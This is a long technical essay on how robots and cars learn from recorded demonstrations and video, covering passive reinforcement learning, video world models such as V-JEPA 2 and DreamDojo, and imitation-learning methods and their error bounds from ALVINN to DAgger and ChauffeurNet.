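Recordings of an active learner contain its mistakes and corrections as well as its successes. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether a second learner can learn from such recordings. They took the design from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

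In the computer version, two neural networks with the same design learned to play Atari games. Both estimated the value of each possible action, meaning the total future reward expected after it. One network, the active agent, played the games, and both then trained on the same batches of its experience in the same order. The other, the passive agent, played only when the researchers tested it, and it generally did much worse. On average over 57 games, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75 percent of the situations the active agent met. The gap also appeared with R2D2, the algorithm whose agent fell off the cliff so often in the apple game.

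A driving example shows how identical data can lead to such different results. Suppose braking is worth 5 in some situation, while swerving and reversing are both worth 2. If the active agent wrongly rates swerving at 6, it will swerve, get a poor result and lower its estimate. The passive agent starts from different random numbers and may wrongly rate reversing at 6. The active agent has no reason to reverse, so the data contain almost nothing to correct this error, and the passive agent reverses in the test.

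Ostrovski and colleagues then gave both agents the same starting point. They trained one agent, copied it, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on the original's further play. The copy began as a strong player, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It still collapsed when the researchers replaced the usual training method with supervised learning on the rewards the original went on to collect. The copy predicted the values of common actions well but those of rare actions badly, and overestimating a few rare actions was enough to ruin its play. Training passive agents longer on the same data made them worse.

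More varied data helped. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, and somewhat better with a larger store of past experience. Letting the passive agent play for itself helped most. When 10 to 20 percent of its training data came from its own play, the gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50 percent the gap disappeared.

This failure is evidence against the idea that a large record of another agent's experience, mistakes included, automatically covers the mistakes a new learner will make. It does not prove that recordings cannot produce a safe robot, because these networks learned action values for games and lacked the built-in caution about unfamiliar actions that many methods for learning from recorded data add. The remedy that worked would require a physical robot to act on its own errors, some of which could be dangerous.

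People can plan recordings to include informative errors. *Bridging the Gap from Supervised Learning to Control* (Brandfonbrener, 2023) describes a robot that learned to grasp a T-shirt from recordings in which the human operator deliberately missed, recovered and then succeeded. The robot's estimate of its chance of success fell at the moment of the missed grasp. When failures and successes were in separate recordings, the estimate fell when the gripper reopened, although the gripper must reopen to recover. The operator could safely demonstrate the failure because missing a T-shirt does no harm.

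### Learning how to experiment

Recordings can also show people finding things out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment purely by imitating an expert. The environment had five variables, A to E, and the way they influenced one another changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

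D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but was the most important influence on E in the test. The agent discovered this new link by experimenting and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy significantly more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or following correlations. In a larger version, where five of ten variables mattered, it also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including sets of variables it had never seen together.

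The result depends on the recordings containing interventions and on the agent being able to intervene during the test. When it could only observe, it could not find the new links. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that an experiment still provides interventional data to someone who only watches it or reads about it in a scientific paper. Silent recordings of people carrying tea are different, because nobody in them chose a speed in order to learn its effect.

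Explanations helped agents interpret what they saw. In another game, the rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at the same time, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict sentences about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned to predict sentences about texture chose by texture. In the tea recordings, a carrier who said "I'm slowing down because I can hear a child" would supply the variable that the camera missed. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, was given four worked examples of experiments in which either of two features could matter. It could then identify a third feature as the one that mattered in a new episode, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

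These experiments used small, simple environments in which the agent could set any variable to any value without doing harm. A robot that tried each control in turn could drop what it was holding if one of them opened the gripper. It could perhaps learn a more careful strategy from recordings of experimenters who nudge a tray and watch what happens, but it would still have to make the nudges itself.

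### When an agent needs a causal model

A robot that only applies the rule u = −0.7x may work for years without knowing a or b. If its motor then loses 90 percent of its strength and the rule stays the same, the tilt of the top-heavy tray grows by 13 percent a step, while that of the self-levelling tray shrinks by 18.5 percent. Because the robot doesn't know a or b, it cannot work out whether the cup is in danger, even if someone tells it exactly how much strength the motor has lost.

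Richens and Everitt proved a general result of this kind. They define an agent's regret as the difference between the best policy's expected reward and its own. If an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, and knows which change has occurred, then its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and when the regret is zero, the model is exact. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose good actions after such changes. The theorem does not depend on the agent's design or training method. So if the training data don't identify the causal model, no method can produce an agent that is robust to all these changes from the data alone. A learner might still succeed if it starts with correct assumptions, such as that every tray of a certain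 make is top-heavy.

The proof covers only tasks where the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying an image. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to other tasks, but they did not prove it for tasks such as carrying a tray. They also required the agent to be robust to changes in every relevant variable, which is more than most robots need. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can pursue a range of goals. The exception is myopic agents, which consider only the immediate result of an action and can be optimal without learning how their actions change the state of the world. This exception does not apply to a robot carrying a hot drink, because a grip that saves effort now may let the cup slip several steps later.

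## World models trained on video

A robot needs data on many cups, grips and surfaces to predict whether a cup will slip. Recordings from robots are expensive because a person usually has to steer the robot by remote control. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot datasets behind earlier world models, and the longest it lists has about 2,900 hours. Video of people cooking, cleaning and repairing things runs to millions of hours, but it contains no motor commands. Engineers therefore usually train the model first on video, to learn how scenes change, and then on a small amount of data from one robot, to learn what that robot's commands do.

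### Predicting without recorded actions

Some models predict the future as pictures. Let x be a real future frame (in compressed form), ε random noise of the same size, and σ a number between 0 and 1. Engineers mix the two,

x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε

and train a network to estimate ε − x from the mixture and the frames that came before. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a plausible future appears. The training error covers the whole picture, so a patterned curtain can take up more of the network's capacity than the cup.

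Other models predict an abstract description of the future. In Meta's V-JEPA 2, an encoder turns each patch of a video into a list of numbers. Engineers hide some patches, and a second network predicts their numbers. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But it could also make prediction trivial by giving every patch the same numbers. To prevent this, the engineers compute the correct answers with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training error cannot change directly.

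Both kinds of model learn what tends to happen next but not what the robot's own actions will cause. One way to address this is to infer a "latent action" that stands in for the missing motor command. In DreamDojo, one network compresses the difference between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, and a second network learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and those numbers. Since 32 numbers cannot hold a whole picture, they mostly describe how the person moved. The world model then trains on the video with these numbers in place of motor commands.

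Gao and colleagues measured how much training on human video helps a humanoid robot's world model predict scenes with unfamiliar objects. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when predicted frames are closer to the real ones. On one test, the model scored 19.95 decibels without human video and 19.92 with human video but no actions. Adding latent actions raised the score to 20.34, and using hand positions measured with a headset gave 20.47. Both gains are small, but on this test human video helped only when the model also had information about what the people were doing.

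The network infers latent actions from the outcome, so they can include changes that the person did not cause. If a cup slips between two frames, the latent action's 32 numbers may encode the slip as part of the action, which makes the world model less likely to learn that a loose grip causes slipping.

### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a smaller network to predict the encoder's abstract description of the next frame from that of the current frame and the robot's movement. They trained this second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a table-top robot arm by remote control. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts, with no labels to distinguish them. Seven numbers gave the gripper's position, orientation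 and opening in each frame, and an action was the change in these numbers from one frame to the next.

A person gives the robot its task as a photograph of the desired result. If z is the description of the present scene, s the state of the gripper, z_g the description of the photograph and P the prediction, the planner looks for the action a that minimises

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and desired descriptions. It draws 800 random actions, keeps the best, draws 800 more around those, and does this for ten rounds. The method is again model predictive control, but in the reported comparison the planner looked only one action ahead, and each action took 16 seconds to choose.

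The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation on over a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from. Each success rate below is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
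| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials, and 16 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 56 to 94 percent. Still, the arms worked in new rooms without any practice there, as the strong claim predicts. People steering other robots made all the mistakes the system learned from.

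The setting was favourable. For picking and placing, the robot received three photographs of the object: in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The planner's score has no separate term for harm, so knocking over a glass counts against a plan only as far as it makes the scene look less like the goal photograph.

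More video did not by itself give better control. Assran and colleagues also adapted an earlier model from NVIDIA's Cosmos series, which predicts images and had been trained on 20 million hours of video. Using this model, the robot reached the target point in 80 percent of trials but never picked up an object and placed it. Planning each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates. Assran and colleagues believed that nobody had reported using a Cosmos model for robot control before, so its makers might have got better results.

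### Larger collections in 2026

DreamDojo, which also comes largely from NVIDIA, was trained on 44,711 hours of video from cameras worn by people. A faster version generates 10.81 frames per second. Gao and colleagues used DreamDojo to evaluate robot policies without running them on a robot. To check its accuracy, they ran several versions of a fruit-packing policy on 20 real table layouts, then simulated the same 80-second attempts with the model. The simulated and real success rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.995), but the simulated rates were often too high. They concluded that the model could not accurately generate subtle failures. It was also poor at simulating uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving.

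For planning, five versions of the policy each proposed an action, DreamDojo predicted the results, and another network chose the action predicted to come closest to completing the next step. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17 percent over the best single version. It nearly doubled the rate compared with choosing among the proposals at random. These are the company's own results, on one task and ten layouts.

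Orca is a world model that predicts abstract states. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gathered 125,000 hours of video for it, but the current version uses only a tenth of that, according to The Decoder's *China's Orca world model matches specialized robotics systems*. Some of the video came with descriptions of what changed, so that the model could use words to connect an event with its cause. The developers then trained a control module on 200 recordings for each of five tasks, including stacking bowls and scooping sugar. They report that Orca matched π0.5, a system built on robot data, and recovered better from failed grasps.

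Dyna Robotics claims to have used over a million hours of first-person video to train DYNA-2, a world-action model, which predicts how a scene will change and also generates the robot's movements. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, gives the company's scores on 14 tasks after further training on robot data. The scores were 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 percent with 10,000, 45 percent with 100,000 and 53 percent with a million. The company calls this a scaling law, but four data points are weak evidence for one. On one task, turning the key of a lockbox, the success rate was zero up to 100,000 hours and 90 percent at a million. If other groups can reproduce that jump, it will be evidence that some skills appear only with very large amounts of video.

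The results for Orca and DYNA-2 measure whether the robot finishes a task. A robot can do that with a good habit even if its model of what its movements do is poor, like the person who used a rule to level both trays.

### Hands and objects

*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers at three American universities and the Toyota Research Institute started with Cosmos 3, a family of models that NVIDIA released for others to build on, and trained it further on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person video from about 14,000 people. They tested it on 150 clips recorded at other sites with different equipment. Given one frame and the person's movements, the model predicted the next 1.6 seconds of video.

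The researchers outlined the hands and the handled objects in the real and predicted videos, then divided the area where the outlines overlapped by the total area they covered. A perfect prediction would score about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects, because the outlining software makes small errors. In one version of the experiment, the model also received a drawing of the person's arm and finger bones for every frame, so it hardly had to work out where the hands would be. With 10,000 hours of video, this model scored 0.78 for hands and 0.51 for objects. A predicted square of the right size would get these scores if it were shifted sideways by about an eighth and a third of its width, respectively. In one example, the model placed a pair of hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong throughout.

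A hundred times more video raised the object score by only 0.09, to 0.53. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.565 for objects and 0.80 for hands. A model four times as large raised the limit for objects by 0.034. At that rate, objects would reach the hands' limit only after six more fourfold increases, or about 4,000 times as many parameters. A training method that put more noise on the regions around moving objects raised the score at 30,000 hours to 0.546. The estimated limits hold only if the curve keeps the same shape beyond 30,000 hours, which nobody has checked with this measure. All the video came from one collection programme.

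Dong and colleagues then adapted the models to a simulated humanoid. They replayed the decisive moment of each attempt in the world model and checked whether judging its video gave the same result, success or failure, as the simulator. The results matched 67 percent of the time without the first-person video, 71 percent with it, and 81 percent when they added the bone drawings and the new training method. A robot that used the best version to check its plans would still misjudge about one in five. The objects were rigid and fairly large, so laundry or a full cup would probably be harder.

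### Physics or appearances

A model could predict the motion of objects badly because it has learned the wrong rule, or because it has learned the right rule but lacks some measurement. Simulations can separate these causes. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple animations of balls rolling, colliding or falling. The first three frames were enough to work out each ball's speed, and the laws of motion determined everything after that.

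For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model in the main experiment had an average velocity error of 0.012 after training on three million videos, close to the 0.010 error of the measuring method itself. When the ball's size and speed were outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, even though the model only had to extend the rule that the ball keeps its speed. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

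The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. A model trained only on fast balls moving in both directions might make a slow ball reverse direction after a few frames. A model trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball, because colour affected the match more than shape did.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. In another simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible sets. When the researchers increased the training data from 6 sets (600,000 videos) to 60 sets (six million videos), the share of physically implausible videos for unseen sets fell from 67 to 10 percent. Broad recordings of kitchens may therefore prepare a robot for new arrangements of familiar objects, but they prepare it less well for speeds or weights outside the recorded range.

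Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether accurate prediction leads a model to the underlying law. They trained a network on simulated orbits, given as lists of positions, and it predicted the paths of planets well even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

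F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had found this law while learning the orbits should have needed few examples. Instead it predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

A heavy planet and a light one with the same position and speed follow nearly the same path around the sun, so the orbits contain almost no information about a planet's mass. No network could have learned the size of the force from the orbits alone. But the orbits show that the pull is towards the sun and weakens with distance, and the extra examples supplied the forces.

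The same method works for other systems whose rules are known. The researchers repeatedly give a trained network small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state of the system. They measure how often it gives the same answer for two inputs in the same state, and how often it gives different answers for inputs in different states. In the board game Othello, two sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Networks trained on Othello games tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which was all they had needed for prediction, rather than by where the pieces were.

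Newer video models show related weaknesses. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark, tests models on cases that involve a single physical law, such as gravity or the conservation of momentum, and on cases that combine several. Models generally did worse on the combined cases, where the position and speed produced by one event have to carry over into the next. They also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes, although the laws were the same. A robot carrying tea would face both difficulties because it works in the real world, where a bump tilts the tray, the tilt moves the liquid, and the liquid moves the cup.

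### What the camera misses

Some of the information that a robot needs never reaches the camera. Suppose a gripper holds a mug between two fingers. To keep it from slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = mg/(2μ)

where m is the mug's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is the friction between finger and mug. An empty 0.3-kilogram mug with a dry surface (μ = 0.5) needs about 3 newtons. If the mug is full and weighs 0.6 kilograms, and its surface is wet (μ = 0.2), it needs about 15. Through an opaque side the two can look identical, and a video of someone lifting the mug does not record how hard they squeezed.

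Dong and colleagues point out that mass, friction and stiffness cannot be fully recovered from a single frame, and that contacts and forces are never visible. The hand also hides the part of the object it touches. A longer clip can help, because a heavy pan swings differently from a light one, but the robot may learn the pan's weight only after lifting it. Orca learns from images and text and has no force or touch input. Robots can measure force, so force data are available in the second stage of training, but they are only as varied as the robot data.

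Simulators represent forces and contacts explicitly, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) comes with a set of synthetic videos of physical interactions. Dong and colleagues suggest combining simulators with learned models. They also note that simulators are weak in the areas where learned models were supposed to help, because friction, contact and deformation are hard to simulate accurately even after engineers fit the simulator's settings to real measurements.

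Accidents are rare in ordinary video because people avoid them. Videos of competent cooks, for example, show few burns. This may partly explain why robots succeeded more often in DreamDojo's simulations than in reality. Gao and colleagues propose training on recordings of robot policies at work, which would include failures, but the robots would first have to fail somewhere to produce that data.

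### Short plans

Engineers can reply that a robot does not need Newton's laws if it predicts only a moment ahead and then looks again. V-JEPA 2 worked this way, and in reaching tests the gripper ended within 4 centimetres of the target. In Dong and colleagues' humanoid experiment, the error grew with time, which favours short plans. The overlap score for objects fell from 0.82 to 0.71 in the 1.4 seconds between the second frame and the sixteenth.

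The evidence supports this reply for moving an arm to a point, for picking up and placing rigid objects in a scene where nothing else moves, and for choosing among the proposals of a policy that already packs fruit fairly well. In these tasks the robot can usually try again after a mistake. The evidence is weak for folding paper, where the model predicted the hands but not the sheet. Pouring and carrying hot liquid depend on quantities that the camera doesn't capture. None of these experiments tested a robot near a moving person.

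Looking again helps only if the robot has time to act on what it sees. A cup that slips off a counter 80 centimetres high reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose an action. DreamDojo's faster version takes about 0.9 seconds to predict one second of events, so a child could step into the robot's path while the model was still predicting an empty floor.

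## Cars taught to drive by copying people

A policy trained by imitation does not have this delay, because it turns sensor readings directly into commands without simulating anything. Driving also suits imitation because people drive competently every day and a car can record what they do. But when the network drives, its small errors lead it into situations that are not in the recordings.

### ALVINN and the driver who never strays

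ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction of travel, rather than on a person's driving. The trained network then drove the van at half a metre a second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a person's driving. He expected that the network would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a good driver would not provide.

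A year later, Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the new version of the network could learn to drive in under five minutes by watching a person. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, describes the method in detail. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to make 14 extra pictures in which the van seemed to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. It also corrected the driver's steering for each picture. For example, a van one metre left of the centre has to follow a right-hand curve with a radius of about 50 metres to be back in the centre ten metres further on.

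Long straight roads caused a different problem. After many similar pictures, the network lost its ability to take curves and steered straight ahead. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 pictures. Each new image and its shifted copies replaced the ten pictures the network already handled best and five others chosen at random. About 50 camera images, or 750 examples including the shifted copies, were enough to train the network. The person drove at about 4 miles per hour during training. Afterwards the network processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile.

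This method produced examples of recovery without anybody leaving the road. It worked because simple geometry determines both how the road looks from a metre to the side and how to steer back. The same method could not have supplied examples of how a cyclist reacts when the van swerves, because geometry does not determine that.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step gets a score from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations the expert encounters, the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability e, averaged over the steps. In the worst case, the recordings contain no recoveries, so after its first mistake the imitator never gets back on course and scores 1 at every remaining step.

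Mistakes do most damage if they all happen at the start. The error probabilities add up to Te over the whole drive, so the imitator could go wrong at the first step with probability Te and then pay 1 at each of T steps. The expected extra cost is

Te × T = T²e

With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the imitator goes wrong at the start of one drive in ten and loses all 100 steps, an average loss of 10 steps per drive. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average loss is about 5 steps, because a mistake halfway through spoils only half the drive. In both cases, doubling the length of the drive makes the average loss about four times as large.

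*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the DAgger ("dataset aggregation") method to avoid this growth. Engineers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these labeled situations to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat.

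To see why this helps, imagine that the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more action to choose. It differs from the expert's choice with probability e, and in that case it adds at most some amount u to the total cost, since the expert is there to repair the damage. Moving the handover from the beginning of the drive to the end takes T such moves, so the extra cost is at most

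uTe

If the expert can recover immediately (u = 1), the bound for T = 100 and e = 0.001 is 0.1, one hundredth of the earlier bound.

The comparison rests on several assumptions. In the first bound, e is the error rate in the expert's situations, but in the second it is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which may be more varied and harder to learn. If e were 0.01 in the learner's situations, the second bound would be 1. The value of u also depends on the mistake, and is small for a drift towards the kerb but large for a turn into oncoming traffic. If one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, u may be as large as T, and uTe is then no better than T²e. DAgger's formal guarantee requires many rounds of training, roughly in proportion to uT, and includes an extra term that shrinks with more rounds. The guarantee also requires that the learner can represent a policy that does well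 on all the collected situations.

Ross and colleagues tested the method in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. More laps by the human expert did not improve pure imitation, because the laps were all very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free from close up.

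The learner has to steer during these rounds, even early on, when it still drives badly. A fall is harmless in a game, but de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) noted in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that on a road it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained learner would reach. DAgger therefore solves the coverage problem by having the agent explore while a person supplies the right answers, which fits the weak claim but not the strong one.

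### When plain imitation is good enough

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and for many years researchers took it as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can do much better when trained with the logarithmic loss, which many systems already use. For each recorded action, the loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave that action. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50 percent and 4.6 if p is 1 percent.

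Their argument looks at whole drives instead of single steps. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert follow the same course, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is driving. If they never disagree, there is no extra cost. If they do, the cost is at most R, the largest total reward available in a drive. In the worst case above, the chance of a disagreement was Te and grew with the length of the drive. Foster and colleagues proved that after training on n complete drives this chance has a limit that shrinks with n and does not depend on T. The reward lost is at most

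8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Take a drive of 100 steps worth up to 1 each, a million candidates and δ = 0.05. About 14,000 recorded drives then guarantee a loss of no more than 1. For a drive twice as long, the same guarantee requires twice as many recordings, where the older analysis would have required four times as many. No method can improve on this growth for every set of candidate policies, even if it may question the expert.

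The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and that one set of learned parameters is used for the whole drive. The third condition is normally met in practice, but human drivers do not meet the first two. They vary from day to day, and with a variable expert the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T. They also follow rules that the car may be unable to represent, such as slowing down on hearing a siren when the car has no microphones. When no candidate matches the expert, the remaining error may again be multiplied by the length of the drive.

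Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking figure, among other tasks, and found that imitation got no worse as the walks became longer. The expert in that test was a neural network, and the imitator had the same design, so it was capable of reproducing the expert's behaviour exactly. They also built cases where asking the expert questions still helps a lot. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct, so a learner that can practise the correction does not need to copy the first move well.

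### Errors in a steering angle

The older bounds count each action as right or wrong, which makes sense for a chess move. But a steering angle can take any value, so a learner will hardly ever match the expert exactly. It might output 3.02 degrees when the expert chose 3.00. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If every step multiplied an error by 1.1, for example, a tenth of a millimetre would become about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

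This can happen even in a stable system, where any disturbance dies away if nobody acts. The proof uses the same kind of ambiguity as the two trays. There are two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates the expert must destabilise one of them, and its small errors then multiply. In a simulation of such a system, plain imitation ended up further off course than random control signals did.

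The proof covers policies whose actions depend only on the present situation and change smoothly with it, with at most a fixed amount of randomness added. It applies to any way of training such a policy from the recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two techniques popular in robot learning fall outside the proof. One is the diffusion policy, which generates an action by removing noise step by step, much as some video models generate a picture. The other is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before it observes the situation again. Both reduced the errors in the simulation, and chunks of four or eight actions did better than single ones. But a car that takes 15 actions a second in chunks of eight would drive for about half a second at a time without responding to anything new.

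More varied demonstrations also help. Plain imitation works even on a system that is unstable without a driver, provided the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert can regain control from them. Pomerleau's shifted images also widened this range. Without such coverage, no method that learns only from watching the expert can rule out exponentially growing errors when the system may be unstable.

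These results are consistent with the walking experiment, even though its joint movements were also continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a learner cannot achieve the kind of exact match that Foster's theorem relies on when it copies a fixed expert with continuous actions. The theorem therefore does not explain why the walking figure did well, but the experiment shows that errors do not always grow exponentially. Neither result lets an engineer predict which case a particular car on a particular road will resemble.

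### More information, worse driving

An imitator can also learn to base the right action on the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second can drive, because it learns to brake for pedestrians while the first learns to brake when the light is on.

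A hypothetical example shows why the recordings do not expose the mistake. Suppose 10,000 frames contain 50 stops, and the driver brakes for 40 frames at each stop. The rule "brake if the brake light was on in the last frame" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 100 errors, so the rule is right 99 percent of the time. When a network that follows this rule drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on. Recording more driving of the same kind would leave the accuracy at 99 percent.

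De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and other researchers call it causal confusion. It is related to the problem of the tea carriers, who could hear a child that was missing from the camera's recording. Here, the recordings do show the cause of the driver's action, but the learner relies on something else. De Haan's team reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. In Pong, networks given this number predicted the expert's moves in recordings held back from training better than networks without it, but scored lower when they played.

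The paper also cites an earlier driving test in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received an overhead image and the car's recent path, and the other received only the image. The network with the extra information better predicted driving data held back from training, but it drove worse, as the table shows.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
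| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, so they are weak evidence on their own, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion. The usual way to check a supervised model before it drives a car is to measure its accuracy on held-back recordings, and here the model that drove worse scored higher on that test.

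As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. Ten inputs give 1,024 subsets, each a guess about what the expert was responding to. To choose among them, engineers either ask the expert about situations in which the guesses disagree most or let the car drive under different guesses and compare the rewards. Both methods need data that is not in the recordings, either new answers from the expert or rewards from further driving. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger, according to the paper.

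More detailed recordings can also help identify what the driver was responding to. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a training method that uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking. A driver about to brake for a pedestrian probably looks at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard light, so gaze data can provide some evidence of why the driver braked without the car having to explore.

### ChauffeurNet and invented mistakes

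Waymo, a self-driving car company, tried in 2018 to teach a neural network to drive from recordings alone. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. To make the task easier, other software recognised the objects around the car and drew them as boxes on a map seen from above, and a separate controller turned the network's planned path into steering and acceleration. Pure imitation was still not enough, because the car would get stuck behind a vehicle parked at the side of a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

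Bansal and colleagues responded by adding artificial driving errors to the training data. They moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth curve through the new point and back to the original course. Some of the altered paths went off the road or through other vehicles, and the researchers kept them so that the network would be trained on such events. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, because otherwise the network might have learned to swerve.

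A path through another car is a bad example to imitate, so the network also needed a training signal that marked it as bad. The recordings contained no collisions, and the researchers did not expect the network to learn to avoid them from careful driving alone. They added a penalty for overlap between the places where the network predicted its own car would be and the places where other objects were. If it gave a 30 percent probability to a spot occupied by a parked van, that spot added 0.3 to the total, which they then averaged over the map. They also penalized other errors, such as leaving the road. In terms of the four requirements, the engineers supplied coverage of accidents and a rough statement of preferences by hand.

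The researchers also had to deal with causal confusion. A network that is given the car's past movement may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, in which case it never stops when it drives by itself. They therefore removed the past movement from half of the training examples, so the network had to rely on the sign.

The finished system handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car past stop signs, traffic lights and other road users. This is good evidence that a system can learn much of driving from recordings when engineers add what the recordings lack, but not that recordings alone are enough. Bansal and colleagues thought that situations such as merging, where each driver reacts to the others, might still require a lot of exploration, which would mean simulating the other drivers.

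### Adding practice in simulation

Four years later, Waymo researchers combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of them for training. The policy π learned from the recordings and from its own driving in simulation at the same time, by maximising

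E[Σ γᵗrₜ] + λ E[ln π(a | s)]

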